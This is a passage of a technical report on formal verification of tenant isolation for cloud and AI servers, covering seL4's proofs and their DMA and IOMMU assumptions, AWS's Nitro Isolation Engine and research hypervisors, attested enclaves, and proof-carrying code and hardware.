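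Availability means that one program can't deprive another of its resources. For memory, this follows largely from the design, because the kernel never allocates memory on its own. It therefore can't run out, and one program can't use up another's share. Guarantees about processor time require a bound on how long each kernel call can take. Researchers computed such bounds for Armv6 processors, but Arm stopped publishing the instruction timings that the analysis needs. Heiser reports that his group has recently repeated the work for open-source 64-bit RISC-V processors.

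All three properties depend on how the system is set up. If the first program gives two tenants write access to the same page, the kernel will correctly let each overwrite the other's data. For some configurations, the seL4 developers offer a start-up program that is proved to set up the system according to a written description of which capabilities each component should hold.

### The size of the proof and what it covers

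The team finished the first correctness proof on 29 July 2009. It took 11 person-years, excluding reusable tools and libraries, and 200,000 lines of proof script for 8,500 lines of C, or about 24 lines of proof per line of code. By 2014, the proofs and specifications had reached 480,000 lines. Andronick (2022) gives more than a million in *The seL4 Verification Journey*, and Heiser now puts the figure well above that. The kernel grew only a little in this time. The added proofs cover further properties and processors, and the team also has to repair the proofs whenever the code changes.

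Proof coverage varies a lot by processor. The table shows the best-covered configuration for each architecture. Its sources are the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, the list of binary proofs in Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*, and Proofcraft's announcements up to August 2026.

| Processor | C code matches specification | Binary matches C code | Integrity | Confidentiality |
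|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 32-bit (ARMv7) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RISC-V 64-bit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Arm 64-bit | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| x86 64-bit | Yes | No | No | No |

The 64-bit Arm entry for confidentiality is new. In March 2026 Heiser expected the confidentiality proof by mid-year, and Proofcraft announced it on 21 August. This version of the kernel can act as a hypervisor, which made the proof harder. Barry (2026) explains that the state of virtual processors and floating-point units is held in physical registers and may remain there after the kernel switches to another program. The earlier security proofs dealt only with objects in memory, so the team had to develop new techniques.

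The x86 row is disappointing for the servers considered here, because Intel and AMD processors use that architecture. The x86 proof stops at the C code, has no security theorems and leaves out the processor's virtualisation features. Serious errors have turned up in those features. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) fixed one that let a malicious virtual machine, together with the program managing it, run arbitrary code in kernel mode.

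The proofs also cover only a single processor core, while a server's host processor has dozens. Two cores running the same copy of the kernel can change the same data at once, so a proof would have to account for every way their steps can interleave. As of April 2026, Proofcraft was still working on a proof for a simpler arrangement in which each core runs its own copy of seL4.

Verification of the mixed-criticality version is further along. This version is meant for systems where vital and less vital tasks share a processor, and it can limit a driver to, for example, 2 microseconds in every 10. In March Heiser described it as unverified and expected the proof in 2027. Proofcraft finished the correctness proof for RISC-V on 29 June 2026 and is now adapting it to 64-bit Arm. Work on these proofs has already revealed several of the errors fixed in version 16.0.0.

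### Removing the assumptions

Apart from the binary check, which covers two architectures, progress on removing the assumptions has been slow.

The developers once proved an earlier version of the boot code correct down to a detailed executable specification, but the current proofs begin after boot. Other research groups have verified assembly code and low-level hardware management in their own systems. The seL4 developers say that fitting all of this into a single framework is clearly possible but still a significant scientific challenge. Arm and RISC-V now have formal descriptions of what each instruction should do, though nothing guarantees that a given chip follows them.

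The memory-management assumptions are subtler. Processors keep recent address translations in a cache called the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), and the proofs assume that the kernel clears stale entries correctly. Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created seL4, has been working on a formal model of the TLB. The kernel also accesses memory through page tables that it edits itself. The developers listed the conditions that make this safe and proved each one, but the machine-checked proof does not guarantee that the list is complete.

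These gaps have left bugs in verified versions of the kernel, and version 16.0.0, released in July 2026, fixed two of them. On 32-bit Arm, a program could map a page, remove the page table underneath it, and then request a cache clean for that page. The kernel didn't check that the page was still mapped, and the whole system crashed. Every earlier version had this bug, including the verified ones, whose proofs assume that cache operations work. The second bug was that the kernel failed to save and restore a register properly when it switched between programs in hypervisor mode on Arm. It closely resembles the leftover processor state that Lyons found in 2012.

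Neither fault contradicts a theorem, since both were in code that the developers list as assumed correct. For the next release, 17.0.0, the developers audited the parts of verified configurations that the proofs don't cover. In *seL4 News*, the seL4 Foundation thanks the AI company Anthropic for reporting several of the problems.

### Direct memory access and the IOMMU

For an AI server, the most troublesome assumption concerns direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device read and write memory by itself. The driver writes an address and a length into the device's registers, and the device makes the transfer. The memory-management unit that enforces seL4's page tables checks only the processor's accesses.

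A hostile driver can use direct memory access (DMA) to get around capabilities. The driver has a capability for the device's registers because it needs one to do its work. If it writes the address of the kernel's page tables into those registers, the device will overwrite the tables without the driver making a forbidden call or the kernel's code running.

The original information-flow proof excluded DMA entirely. Andronick (2018) summarised the general assumption as "DMA off or trusted". An accelerator can't work with DMA off, because it fetches its data directly from the host's memory.

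The remaining option is trust, which verifying the driver could justify. This may be realistic for simple devices. LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, has an Ethernet driver of 569 lines, against 4,775 for the Linux driver for the same hardware, and Heiser reports that automated tools appear able to verify components of this size. A GPU driver does far more, including key exchange and encrypted transfers. Even a perfect driver wouldn't be enough, because the accelerator's own firmware and circuits determine which addresses it actually accesses.

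An IOMMU (input-output memory-management unit) sits between devices and memory. It looks up each request in a table for the device that sent it and blocks any request the table doesn't allow. Arm calls its version the System MMU. LionsOS can run an unmodified Linux driver inside a virtual machine and use the IOMMU to confine the device. Heiser says the driver's virtual machine then cannot compromise the rest of the system.

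The design is sound, but the proofs don't yet support the claim. According to the seL4 Foundation, none of the verified configurations accounts for an IOMMU. On an archived page, Trustworthy Systems describes work under way to remove the DMA assumption using Arm's System MMU, but the assumption is still on the list of assumptions. The August 2026 confidentiality proof also depends on it.

To include the IOMMU, engineers would first have to give the adversary a new move: at any moment, device $d$ may try to read or write any address $x$. Let $T_d(x)$ be the real memory location that the IOMMU's table assigns to $x$, if there is one, and let $M_d$ be the memory that the capabilities of $d$'s driver cover. The proof would need the invariant

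$T_d(x) = p \Rightarrow p \in M_d$

for every device and address, with a matching condition for read-only pages. Since $M_d$ never includes the kernel's own data, the device could not touch the kernel.

Preserving this invariant through every kernel call is the hard part. Suppose a program revokes the driver's access to a page and then retypes the page as a page table. Before anyone reuses the page, the kernel has to delete the page's entry from $T_d$, make the IOMMU drop any cached copy of it, and wait for transfers already in progress to finish. If the kernel skips any of these steps, the device may write into a live page table.

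Devices also keep writing to memory while the kernel runs. The existing proofs treat the kernel as a single sequence of steps, with interrupts mostly off. Much of that reasoning would still hold if devices couldn't reach kernel memory. But the kernel reads messages from buffers in the programs' memory, and a device could change a buffer between two reads. The proof would have to show that the code still works correctly when this happens. The boot code, which the proofs don't cover, would have to switch the IOMMU on before any device could start a transfer.

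With all this in place, the theorem would assume that the IOMMU's circuit enforces its tables and correctly identifies the sender of each request, instead of assuming that devices behave well. This is a much smaller assumption, and designers can apply formal methods to the IOMMU's circuit as they can to other circuits.

The IOMMU would still protect only the host's memory. If two tenants share an accelerator, the IOMMU can hold a separate table for each, but it relies on the accelerator to label every request with the right tenant. It can't detect when the accelerator mixes up the tenants' data in its own memory, and traffic on direct links between accelerators never passes through it. A confidentiality theorem for the whole server would need a model of what remains in the accelerator's memory and registers when one tenant replaces another.

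## Verified hypervisors and enclave monitors in the cloud

The seL4 developers wrote a small kernel for others to build systems on, whereas a cloud provider usually starts with a large hypervisor that already runs its customers' machines. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has used its Nitro Hypervisor since 2017. It isolates virtual machines, but it also contains device drivers, business logic and AWS-specific features. AWS did not design it for verification, and proving the whole program correct would be very hard. The alternative is to move the few operations that isolation depends on into a small component and prove that component correct.

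### Moving the page tables out of the hypervisor

In 1981 John Rushby coined the term "separation kernel" for a minimal component that enforces a partition set elsewhere. On a cloud server built this way, the hypervisor still controls which virtual machines are created, how much memory each one gets and when each one runs, but it must call the small component to change a virtual machine's memory.

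Arm processors use two tables to translate an address used inside a virtual machine. The guest's operating system controls the first, which maps the address to what the guest treats as a physical address. The stage-two table maps that to a real location in memory, so whoever writes the stage-two table determines which memory the virtual machine can reach.

Here is a much simplified call for adding a page:

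```
map(v, x, p):
    if owner[p] != FREE: return ERROR
    fill page p with zeros
    owner[p] = v
    table[v][x] = p
    return OK
```

The hypervisor calls `map` to put page $p$ at address $x$ in virtual machine $v$. If $T_v$ is the stage-two table of $v$, the invariant is

$T_v(x) = p \Rightarrow \mathrm{owner}(p) = v$

Each page has at most one owner, so no page can be in the tables of two machines. The call preserves this invariant. If $p$ already has an owner, the call changes nothing. If $p$ is free, the invariant implies that no table contains it yet, so the new entry is the only one. The hypervisor's own table follows the same rule, so the hypervisor can't read guests' pages.

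This argument doesn't depend on the hypervisor's code. It allows any call with any inputs in any order, so it holds even if an attacker controls the hypervisor. In the general form of a security theorem, this moves the hypervisor, a large program, from the system $S$ to the adversary $A$, so engineers don't have to verify it.

The argument assumes that calls happen one at a time. If two cores call `map` to give the same free page to different virtual machines, both calls can pass the check before either records an owner, and the two machines end up sharing the page. Locks prevent this, but they have to be correct too.

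### The Nitro Isolation Engine

AWS applied this design in the Nitro Isolation Engine, which it announced in December 2025. *AWS' powerful Graviton5 CPU makes its debut* (Wheatley, 2026) reported the launch of the first servers that use it on 10 June 2026. They run on Graviton5, AWS's own 192-core Arm-based processor. The engine sits beneath the Nitro Hypervisor, and *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) says its main job is to control the stage-two tables. The engine also mediates access to processor registers and devices, and it is always on.

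The best public explanation of the proof is Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*. The engineers wrote the engine in μRust, a subset of Rust that omits features such as dynamic dispatch, where a program chooses at run time which function to call. They defined the meaning of μRust in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and gave each verified program a contract, with a precondition $P$ on the state before it runs and a postcondition $Q$ on the state afterwards.

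To check a contract, they work backwards from $Q$ to find the least that must hold beforehand, called the weakest precondition. For the addition of two unsigned 64-bit numbers, this is

$\mathrm{wp}(x+y,\ Q) = (x+y < 2^{64}) \wedge Q(x+y)$

They then have to prove that $P$ implies it. The contracts also require the program to terminate without runtime errors from every state that satisfies $P$. An overflow like the one that would break the simplified *retype* in seL4 would make this proof fail.

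The contracts use separation logic, in which $P * R$ means that $P$ and $R$ describe separate parts of memory. Its most useful rule is

$\{P\}\ c\ \{Q\} \Rightarrow \{P * R\}\ c\ \{Q * R\}$

If program $c$ meets its contract using only the memory that $P$ describes, then anything true of the rest of memory stays true. A contract for `map` can therefore mention only one virtual machine's table.

Specifications still get long. For example, a guest can make a call to switch on one of its virtual processors. If a virtual processor tries to switch itself on, the engine should return the error AlreadyOn and change nothing else. The formal statement of this one case is complex, partly because it must include every check the call passes before that point.

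Mulligan reports separate proofs of the locks, using Verus and Iris. Verus automatically checks Rust code against a specification, and Iris is a framework for reasoning about concurrent programs. Parno (2026) confirms in *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus* that Amazon uses Verus on key components of the engine. The lock proofs address concurrency between cores, which seL4's verified configurations avoid by using only one core. But they use different tools from the main proof, so a reviewer has to check how the lock proofs and the main proof fit together. Amazon Science has promised a later post on concurrent code.

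The Isabelle/HOL models and proofs grew from about 260,000 lines in December to 330,000 by the launch. Amazon Science calls this comparable in scale to seL4, which is fair for the first seL4 proof but not for the much longer current one. Another Amazon article, *Isabelle/HOL*, attributes much of the total to specifications of the processor, the Rust code, the behaviour of each call and the security properties.

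The specifications of the processor and the security properties need the most careful review. An error in a call's specification is more likely to surface, because that specification has to match both the code below it and the security model above it. The team also generated programs from some specifications and used them to test conformance.

### The observer and the permitted disclosures

The confidentiality proof applies noninterference one step at a time. Let $s \sim_o t$ mean that observer $o$ cannot distinguish state $s$ from state $t$. Every step must then satisfy

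$s \sim_o t \wedge s \to s' \wedge t \to t' \Rightarrow s' \sim_o t'$

In an example from Amazon Science, a program sets a public register to 1 whenever a private one is 1. This breaks the condition because the observer can work out the secret from the public register. If every step satisfies the condition, no sequence of steps can reveal the secret.

This condition is too strict for a useful virtual machine. A guest that switches on a second virtual processor has to reveal this to the hypervisor, which schedules it. Chong, Dockins and colleagues, in a 2026 conference abstract, therefore describe the property as holding "up to permitted declassification flows". We can write this by letting $D(s)$ be the information that a guest may release in the next step, and adding a condition:

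$s \sim_o t \wedge D(s) = D(t) \wedge s \to s' \wedge t \to t' \Rightarrow s' \sim_o t'$

The theorem does not protect anything in $D$, the list of permitted disclosures. If $D$ contained the guest's whole memory, the theorem would still be true but worthless, so a reviewer should read the list early.

The guarantee depends just as much on the definition of the observer. Chong and colleagues call theirs "expansive" and say that it monitors system actions. The public summaries don't mention timing or caches, so a tenant should not assume that the proof covers an attacker who can measure timing.

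Integrity needs only one run. If an operation on virtual machine $v$ changes the state from $s$ to $s'$, then for every other machine $w$

$\mathrm{private}_w(s') = \mathrm{private}_w(s)$

This doesn't restrict what an operation on $w$ can do to $w$ itself. For example, a faulty call to pause $w$ could corrupt $w$'s registers without violating the condition, so the functional-correctness proof has to rule that out.

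### Covered calls, assumptions and outside review

Mulligan's announcement said that the engine "behaves as specified for all operations", but the verification covers less than that. At launch, Saidi wrote in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that it covered only the calls that bring up, run and tear down a virtual machine. Chong and colleagues also list guest power management, various utility calls and part of the code that handles aborts, such as failed memory accesses, as covered. They plan to add PCI device management and the virtual interrupt controller.

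An accelerator is normally a PCI device, so the missing device code matters for AI servers. That code determines which virtual machine controls the accelerator, and a mistake in it could give one tenant access to another's device.

The gaps may also affect the verified calls. If an unverified call can write to the same tables, an error in it could create a state that the verified calls were not proved to handle. Saidi's isolation claim allows for this because it is limited to "any sequence of events covered by the verification".

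AWS discusses the scope and assumptions in a white paper. Saidi gives two examples, the correctness of the Rust compiler and of the hardware. The method adds others:

- The definition of μRust in Isabelle has to agree with what the compiler does.
- The model of Graviton5 has to describe the real chip.
- Code outside the proof must not break the invariants.

The proof is therefore about the source code of a shipped product and, unlike seL4's on two architectures, doesn't extend to the binary.

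Outsiders did not have general access to the engine's code and proofs at launch. Saidi wrote that AWS planned to let third parties inspect both, which could mean access for a few chosen reviewers rather than publication. AWS had already open-sourced AutoCorrode, its library for proofs about μRust. Attendees of a 2026 tutorial at PLDI, a programming languages conference, could work on examples from the engine.

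Isabelle could recheck the quarter-million-line version of the proof in half an hour on an ordinary laptop. Reviewers would need much longer to read the specifications and decide whether they describe the isolation that tenants want.

### Tenant, hypervisor and operator

*Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) lists insiders, cloud operators and co-tenants among the parties a customer may want protection from. For a proof, the useful division is between hostile tenants, hypervisors and operators, because each can take different actions.

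A hostile tenant can run any code in its own virtual machine and make any call available to guests. It can't choose where its memory is or when other tenants run. A proof against this adversary may assume the hypervisor is honest, so it can also cover availability, such as a guarantee that every tenant gets its share of processor time.

A hostile hypervisor can also create virtual machines, move their memory, stop them and send false interrupts. This adversary is realistic even if the provider is honest, since a tenant could exploit a bug to take control of the hypervisor. Availability can no longer be proved against this adversary, because the hypervisor can keep the guest from ever running. The Nitro proof covers both a hostile tenant and a hostile hypervisor, but only for the calls on its list.

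A hostile operator can replace the verified component. AWS writes the Nitro Isolation Engine and controls the machines, so the proof doesn't prevent AWS from installing a different one. Wilson describes other barriers: separate hardware for storage and networking, hosts with no remote login, logged administrative interfaces and restrictions in the service terms. NCC Group, a security company, reviewed the architecture in 2023 and supported AWS's claims about operator access, but AWS didn't announce the engine until two years later. A tenant who distrusts AWS would need attestation that identifies the engine's binary and evidence that this binary came from the verified source. An operator can also physically attack the memory bus, which the proof doesn't cover.

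### Verified monitors from research groups

The same design had already worked in research systems. Columbia Engineering announced SeKVM in 2021 as "the first formally verified system for cloud computing", while AWS claims the first verified hypervisor deployed in a commercial cloud. SeKVM is a modified version of KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. Its developers moved control of memory and processor state into a core of a few thousand lines of code and treated the rest of KVM and Linux as hostile. They used the proof assistant Rocq to prove that virtual machines' data stays confidential and intact.

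The SeKVM researchers also had to deal with relaxed memory, where one core may see another core's writes out of order. In `map`, a second core might see the new table entry before it sees the zeros, and read the page's old contents. A proof that assumes writes appear in program order misses this error. The researchers proved their security properties for the simpler model first and then for a relaxed one.

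Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture builds this kind of separation into the processor. Hardware reserves memory for protected virtual machines called realms, and a firmware monitor manages them at the hypervisor's request. Researchers from Columbia and Arm used Rocq to verify a prototype of the monitor, including concurrent changes to its page tables. A manufacturer that ships different monitor code would have to repair or repeat the proof.

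Komodo, from 2017, is a verified monitor for enclaves, which are protected regions for parts of a program. It runs on older Arm hardware and treats the operating system as hostile. VeriSMo runs inside virtual machines on AMD processors and protects them. It is written in Rust and verified with Verus. The verification had to allow for a hypervisor that can interrupt VeriSMo and change the hardware's state between any two steps, which makes ordinary reasoning about one instruction after another unsafe.

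### AMD and Intel: models of the specification

AMD calls its memory encryption for virtual machines Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV). The SEV-SNP version adds a reverse map table, which records the owner of every physical page, much like the `owner` array in `map`. The hypervisor keeps its own page tables, but the hardware blocks accesses that conflict with the reverse map table. Intel's equivalent, TDX, uses a firmware module to manage protected memory.

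Weerasena, Das and Mishra (2026), in *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization*, modeled SEV from AMD's public specifications and reference implementations. Das works at AMD. The model's data structures and commands take about 1,100 lines of Rosette, a language that turns questions about programs into formulas for the solver Z3. The adversary is a hypervisor that can start, pause and stop virtual machines and run arbitrary instructions. The researchers assume that an honest provider set up the platform, so the model doesn't cover a hostile operator who tampers with the setup.

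They report that all 14 confidentiality properties and all 7 integrity properties hold. One of the two availability properties, that the hypervisor always regains control from a guest, also holds. The other, that a guest eventually makes progress, fails because the hypervisor controls scheduling.

The checks printed in the paper are fairly narrow. One assigns a page to guest number 42 and uses Z3 to search for a different guest that owns the same page. Another considers sequences of four launch states. These checks can catch mistakes in the design, but they are much weaker than an invariant proved for every sequence of commands. The model also leaves out the low-level behaviour of the processor and isn't the firmware that AMD ships, so AMD could have implemented a sound design incorrectly.

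Weerasena and colleagues describe a security review of Intel's TDX in which Google identified 81 possible avenues of attack and confirmed 10 as security flaws. They also cite a formal verification of the life cycle of TDX's protected virtual machines. Verifying a model of that life cycle can show that the intended order of operations is safe, but it cannot find a coding error in the module that carries them out.

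| Result | Strongest adversary covered | Properties | Method | What the proof is about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitro Isolation Engine | Hypervisor, for covered calls | Correctness, confidentiality, integrity | Isabelle/HOL; Iris and Verus for locks | Source code of a shipped component |
| SeKVM | Hypervisor outside the verified core | Confidentiality, integrity | Rocq | Core of a research hypervisor |
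| Arm realm monitor | Hypervisor | Correctness, confidentiality, integrity | Rocq | Prototype firmware |
| VeriSMo | Hypervisor | Correctness, confidentiality, integrity | Verus | Code of a research module |
| SEV model | Hypervisor, after an honest setup | 22 of 23 listed properties | Rosette and Z3 | Hand-written model |

### Proofs about attested enclaves

Even with a correct monitor, a tenant still has to decide whether to trust a result the machine returns. *Cerisier* (Rousseau, Carnier and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a logic for proofs about trusted code, hostile code and attested enclaves together. According to the paper, earlier verification covered only one component at a time, such as the cryptography.

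In the simplest example, a client uses an enclave to compute a value, here 42, but has to go through hostile code to start the enclave and collect the result. The enclave attaches an attestation to its result. The client checks that the attestation belongs to an enclave with the expected identity, which includes a hash of the enclave's code, and stops if the check fails. The theorem is that if the client continues, the value is 42, whatever the hostile code does.

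The proof has three parts. The first shows that the enclave's code only ever attests the value 42. The second uses a "universal contract", a theorem about all possible code on the machine. It guarantees that hostile code can't produce a value that passes as the enclave's unless that value satisfies the condition already proved for the enclave. The third shows that the client's code is correct, using this contract wherever that code hands control to the adversary. The same method works for two enclaves that attest to each other and for a simple model of a trusted sensor.

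Rocq checks all of these proofs, but they are about an idealised machine loosely based on CHERI, a processor design in which hardware capabilities control access to memory. The machine's registers hold integers of unlimited size, so arithmetic never overflows, whereas on a real processor it can. The proofs also cover only local attestation, where the client and the enclave run on the same machine. A cloud tenant needs remote attestation, so the proofs would also have to cover the hardware's signing key and its signatures.

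## Proof-carrying code and proof-carrying hardware

AWS wrote both the Nitro Isolation Engine and the proof about it, so a tenant who can't see either has to take the company's word that Isabelle accepted the proof. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) of Carnegie Mellon University described proof-carrying code, a method that lets the receiver of a program do the checking instead. The producer ships the program with a proof that it is safe, and the receiver runs a small checker on the proof before loading the program.

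In their experiments, the receiver was an operating-system kernel and the programs were packet filters, short routines that users install in the kernel to select the network packets they want. A filter runs fastest inside the kernel, but an unsafe one could overwrite anything there. A digital signature doesn't solve this problem because, as Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) points out, even trusted people and the compilers they write make mistakes.

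### How the receiver checks the code

The kernel's designers first publish a safety policy with three parts. A precondition lists what the kernel guarantees when it calls the program, such as which addresses the program may read. A set of axioms defines the rules that a proof may use. A procedure called the verification-condition generator turns machine code into a logical formula. If the formula is true, the code never breaks the policy.

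The producer runs the generator on its code, proves the resulting formula, and ships the code with the proof. The receiver runs the generator on the code it received and checks that the proof establishes the resulting formula.

The generator works backwards from the end of the program, much like the weakest-precondition method AWS used. For an instruction $k$ that loads the word at address $a$ into register $r$, the rule is

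$VC_k = \mathrm{readable}(a) \wedge VC_{k+1}[r := \mathrm{mem}(a)]$

The address must be readable, and whatever the rest of the program needs must hold once $r$ contains the loaded value.

Here is a fragment with one array access. The kernel calls it with an array $a$ of $n$ words and an index $i$, both $n$ and $i$ being unsigned numbers:

```
1: if i >= n: goto 4
2: x = a[i]
3: return x
4: return 0
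```

Let $R(j)$ mean that the program may read $a[j]$. The precondition is that $R(j)$ holds for every $j < n$. Lines 3 and 4 need nothing, line 2 needs $R(i)$, and the program reaches line 2 only if $i < n$. The receiver therefore derives

$\forall i,n:\ (\forall j:\ j<n \Rightarrow R(j)) \Rightarrow (i<n \Rightarrow R(i))$

The proof is short, since it only has to put $i$ in place of $j$.

Suppose an attacker intercepts the package and deletes line 1. The formula the receiver derives now ends in $R(i)$ alone, so the shipped proof no longer proves it. The attacker can't write a valid replacement, because the new formula is false, for example when $n=4$ and $i=9$. Changing `>=` to `>` fails in the same way at $i=n$. The attacker could insert $i<n$ into the proof as an extra step, but the checker would reject it because it doesn't follow from the published rules.

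Some changes to the code still pass the proof check. If the attacker changes the last line to `return 1`, the formula stays the same and the old proof is still valid. The code is as safe as before but returns a different answer. An attacker could use this to make a packet filter drop every packet its owner wants, so the owner also needs a signature or a stronger property.

### The packet-filter experiment

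Necula and Lee wrote four packet filters by hand in assembly language for the DEC Alpha processor. The safety policy let a filter read the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, write only to the scratch area, and jump only forward, so every filter was guaranteed to finish.

| Filter accepts | Instructions | Code and proof together | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 ms |
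| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 ms |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 ms |
| TCP packets to one port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 ms |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. The researchers' own theorem prover, which they called a toy, found each proof in 5 to 10 seconds once they had added some facts about arithmetic to it.

They then ran the filters on 200,000 packets recorded from a busy university network. The standard method, the BSD Packet Filter, interprets each filter and checks its memory accesses as it runs, and was about 10 times slower than the proof-carrying filters. The proof-carrying filters also ran about 25% faster than filters protected by software fault isolation, which inserts checks into the machine code. The test favored fault isolation by letting its filters read anywhere in a 2,048-byte block, even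 past the end of the packet. The proof-carrying TCP filter made up the time spent checking its proof after 1,200 packets when compared with the BSD filter, and after 28,000 when compared with fault isolation. At the network's average of 1,000 packets per second, 28,000 packets took about half a minute.

These programs were easy to prove safe because none of them had a loop, which would need an invariant. Necula's 1997 paper has the code producer attach an invariant to each loop, and demonstrates this on a routine that sums a list. No program can find suitable invariants in every case, and Necula and Lee considered proof generation one of the most serious obstacles to practical use. Their processor model also omits the cache and instruction timing, so a certified filter could still leak a secret through its running time.

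Linux now accepts small programs of this kind without a proof. A verifier in the kernel analyses each one from scratch, and flaws in that verifier have let programs reach arbitrary kernel memory. Most Linux distributions let only privileged users load such programs.

### What the receiver still has to trust

Proof-carrying code removes the producer, its compiler and its theorem prover from the trusted computing base, leaving the policy, the verification-condition generator and the proof checker. The checker took about five pages of C because Necula and Lee wrote proofs in a language where checking a proof amounts to checking types. They suggested that anyone who distrusted their checker could write another.

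The rules in the policy are a bigger risk. The 1997 policy contained rules about how a particular compiler lays out data in memory. For example, one rule defined a non-empty list as the address of two readable words. If a rule like this doesn't match what the compiler does, the checker will accept a valid proof about an unsafe program.

Andrew Appel's foundational proof-carrying code reduces this risk. It defines types from first principles in a basic logic, so the layout rules become lemmas that must be proved. It also moves the meaning of each machine instruction out of the generator's program code and into explicit logical definitions. The receiver then trusts the logic, those definitions and the checker, and can accept code from several programming languages under one policy. The proofs become more complicated, but the checker will catch a mistake in them, which it could not do for a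 trusted rule.

Klein, Nanz, Wildmoser and Nipkow kept the verification condition generator and used Isabelle/HOL to prove it sound. They tried it on a simple assembly language with a safety policy that prohibits arithmetic overflow.

### Certificates for circuits

Researchers first applied proof-carrying hardware to reconfigurable chips, whose logic a customer can change by loading a new configuration file. A customer who buys a configuration may lack the time and computing power to verify it. *Proof-Carrying Hardware via IC3* (Isenberg and Wehrheim, 2014) describes two earlier approaches, then presents a new one.

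Stephanie Drzevitzky's certificates show that a delivered circuit computes the same thing as its specification. Both sides build a *miter*, a circuit that feeds the same inputs to the implementation and the specification and outputs 1 if their results differ. They translate "the miter outputs 1" into a formula made of clauses, each of which is a list of alternatives such as "$x$ or not $y$". The circuits agree exactly when no assignment satisfies all the clauses. The certificate is a list of resolution steps, each of which applies the rule

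$(x \vee \alpha),\ (\neg x \vee \beta) \ \vdash\ (\alpha \vee \beta)$

The list of steps ends in the empty clause, which no assignment of values can satisfy. Checking the steps is much easier than finding them. But the method covers circuits with memory only for a fixed number of time steps, though it also covers circuits without memory. The certificates reached 700 MB.

In 2012 Love, Jin and Makris proposed a framework for circuit blocks that chip designers buy from other companies. The vendor describes the block in a subset of Verilog, a circuit-design language, and proves its properties in the proof assistant Coq (now Rocq). Vendors can prove many more properties this way, but a person has to guide the proofs. Isenberg and Wehrheim note that the paper gave no measurements.

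Isenberg and Wehrheim's own certificate is an inductive invariant. The supplier runs IC3, an algorithm that finds such invariants automatically, and ships the result $F$ with the circuit. The customer builds formulas for the circuit's starting states, its steps and the safety property $P$, and asks a solver to confirm that none of these has a solution:

$\mathrm{Start}(s) \wedge \neg F(s)$

$F(s) \wedge \mathrm{Step}(s,s') \wedge \neg F(s')$

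$F(s) \wedge \neg P(s)$

The formulas are the negations of the usual three conditions on an invariant: it holds at the start, every step preserves it, and it implies the property.

For the wiping controller, $F$ would require the first $c$ words to be zero during *wipe* and all words to be zero during *open*. Suppose the memory has four words and a supplier alters the controller to open it after clearing only three. The state with $c=3$, three zeros and a 7 in the last word satisfies $F$, but the next step opens the memory with the 7 still in it. The second formula now has a solution, so the customer rejects the circuit. If the supplier weakens $F$ to allow this step, $F$ no longer implies the property and the third check fails. An altered $F$ that passes all three checks is another valid proof.

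The table gives times for some of the circuits that Isenberg and Wehrheim tried. The last three are from a model-checking competition.

| Circuit | Finding the invariant | Checking it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit multiplier | 0.28 s | 0.01 s | 28 |
| 32-bit multiplier | 55.18 s | 0.04 s | about 1,400 |
| 128-bit multiplier | 73,910 s | 0.17 s | about 430,000 |
| 6s206rb025 | 2.92 s | 1.11 s | 2.6 |
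| 6s313r | 29.00 s | 7.06 s | 4.1 |
| 6s364rb03158 | 512.93 s | 22.52 s | 23 |

The supplier spent over 20 hours on the largest multiplier, and the customer spent less than a fifth of a second. Isenberg and Wehrheim report certificates of less than 1.5 KB. On the competition circuits, though, the customer's advantage was sometimes tiny. Checking slows down when a single step of the circuit is complicated, because the second formula becomes hard to solve. The researchers suggest sending a resolution proof for that formula too, which would bring back some of the size problem.

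The customer still has to trust the checker and the program that builds the formulas. The checker includes a solver, so it is much larger than Necula and Lee's five pages of C. Isenberg and Wehrheim's certificates cover only safety properties, so certifying secrecy would require an invariant for two copies of the circuit.

### Checking a certificate without publishing the design

The second of the three formulas contains $\mathrm{Step}$, which is the circuit. A customer therefore can't check the certificate without the design, which accelerator vendors don't publish. The certificate itself also reveals how the wiping works, since it includes the statement "the first $c$ words are zero".

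Firmware is easier in this respect, because proof-carrying code needs only the binary. NVIDIA already distributes the H100's GSP firmware as a binary, so it could ship a proof without releasing source code. The loop invariants would still reveal something about the firmware's data structures to competitors.

A vendor can let a few inspectors see the design under a confidentiality agreement, as AWS plans to do with the Nitro Isolation Engine. If the design comes with a certificate, an inspector can bring a trusted checker to the vendor's site instead of following the whole design, so repeating the inspection for every new release takes less work. However, the certified property refers to signals in the circuit, so the inspector still has to make sure that a signal labelled "host may read" controls the host's access. The inspector must also record which design passed. For firmware, a published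 hash would be enough, but attestation can't identify a circuit's gates, so the vendor could show one design and manufacture another. Everyone else also has to trust the inspector, which proof-carrying code was supposed to make unnecessary.

The other reply is a zero-knowledge proof, a protocol in which one party convinces another that a statement is true while revealing almost nothing else. In *Proving UNSAT in Zero Knowledge*, Luo, Antonopoulos and colleagues (2022) built ZKUNSAT, a protocol of this kind for resolution proofs. According to a summary of the paper, the motivation is that a security proof may itself reveal sensitive methods or intellectual property.

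ZKUNSAT relies on commitments, which work like sealed envelopes: the verifier can't look inside, and the prover can't change the contents later. The prover assigns a number $\phi(l)$ to each literal $l$ (a variable or its negation) and turns each clause into a polynomial with those numbers as its roots:

$C(X) = (X-\phi(l_1))(X-\phi(l_2))\cdots(X-\phi(l_m))$

It commits to the polynomials of all the clauses. To show that a clause $R$ follows from $C_0$ and $C_1$ by resolution on $x$, it proves that there are hidden polynomials $W_0$ and $W_1$ with

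$W_0\,C_0 = R\,(X-\phi(x))$ and $W_1\,C_1 = R\,(X-\phi(\neg x))$

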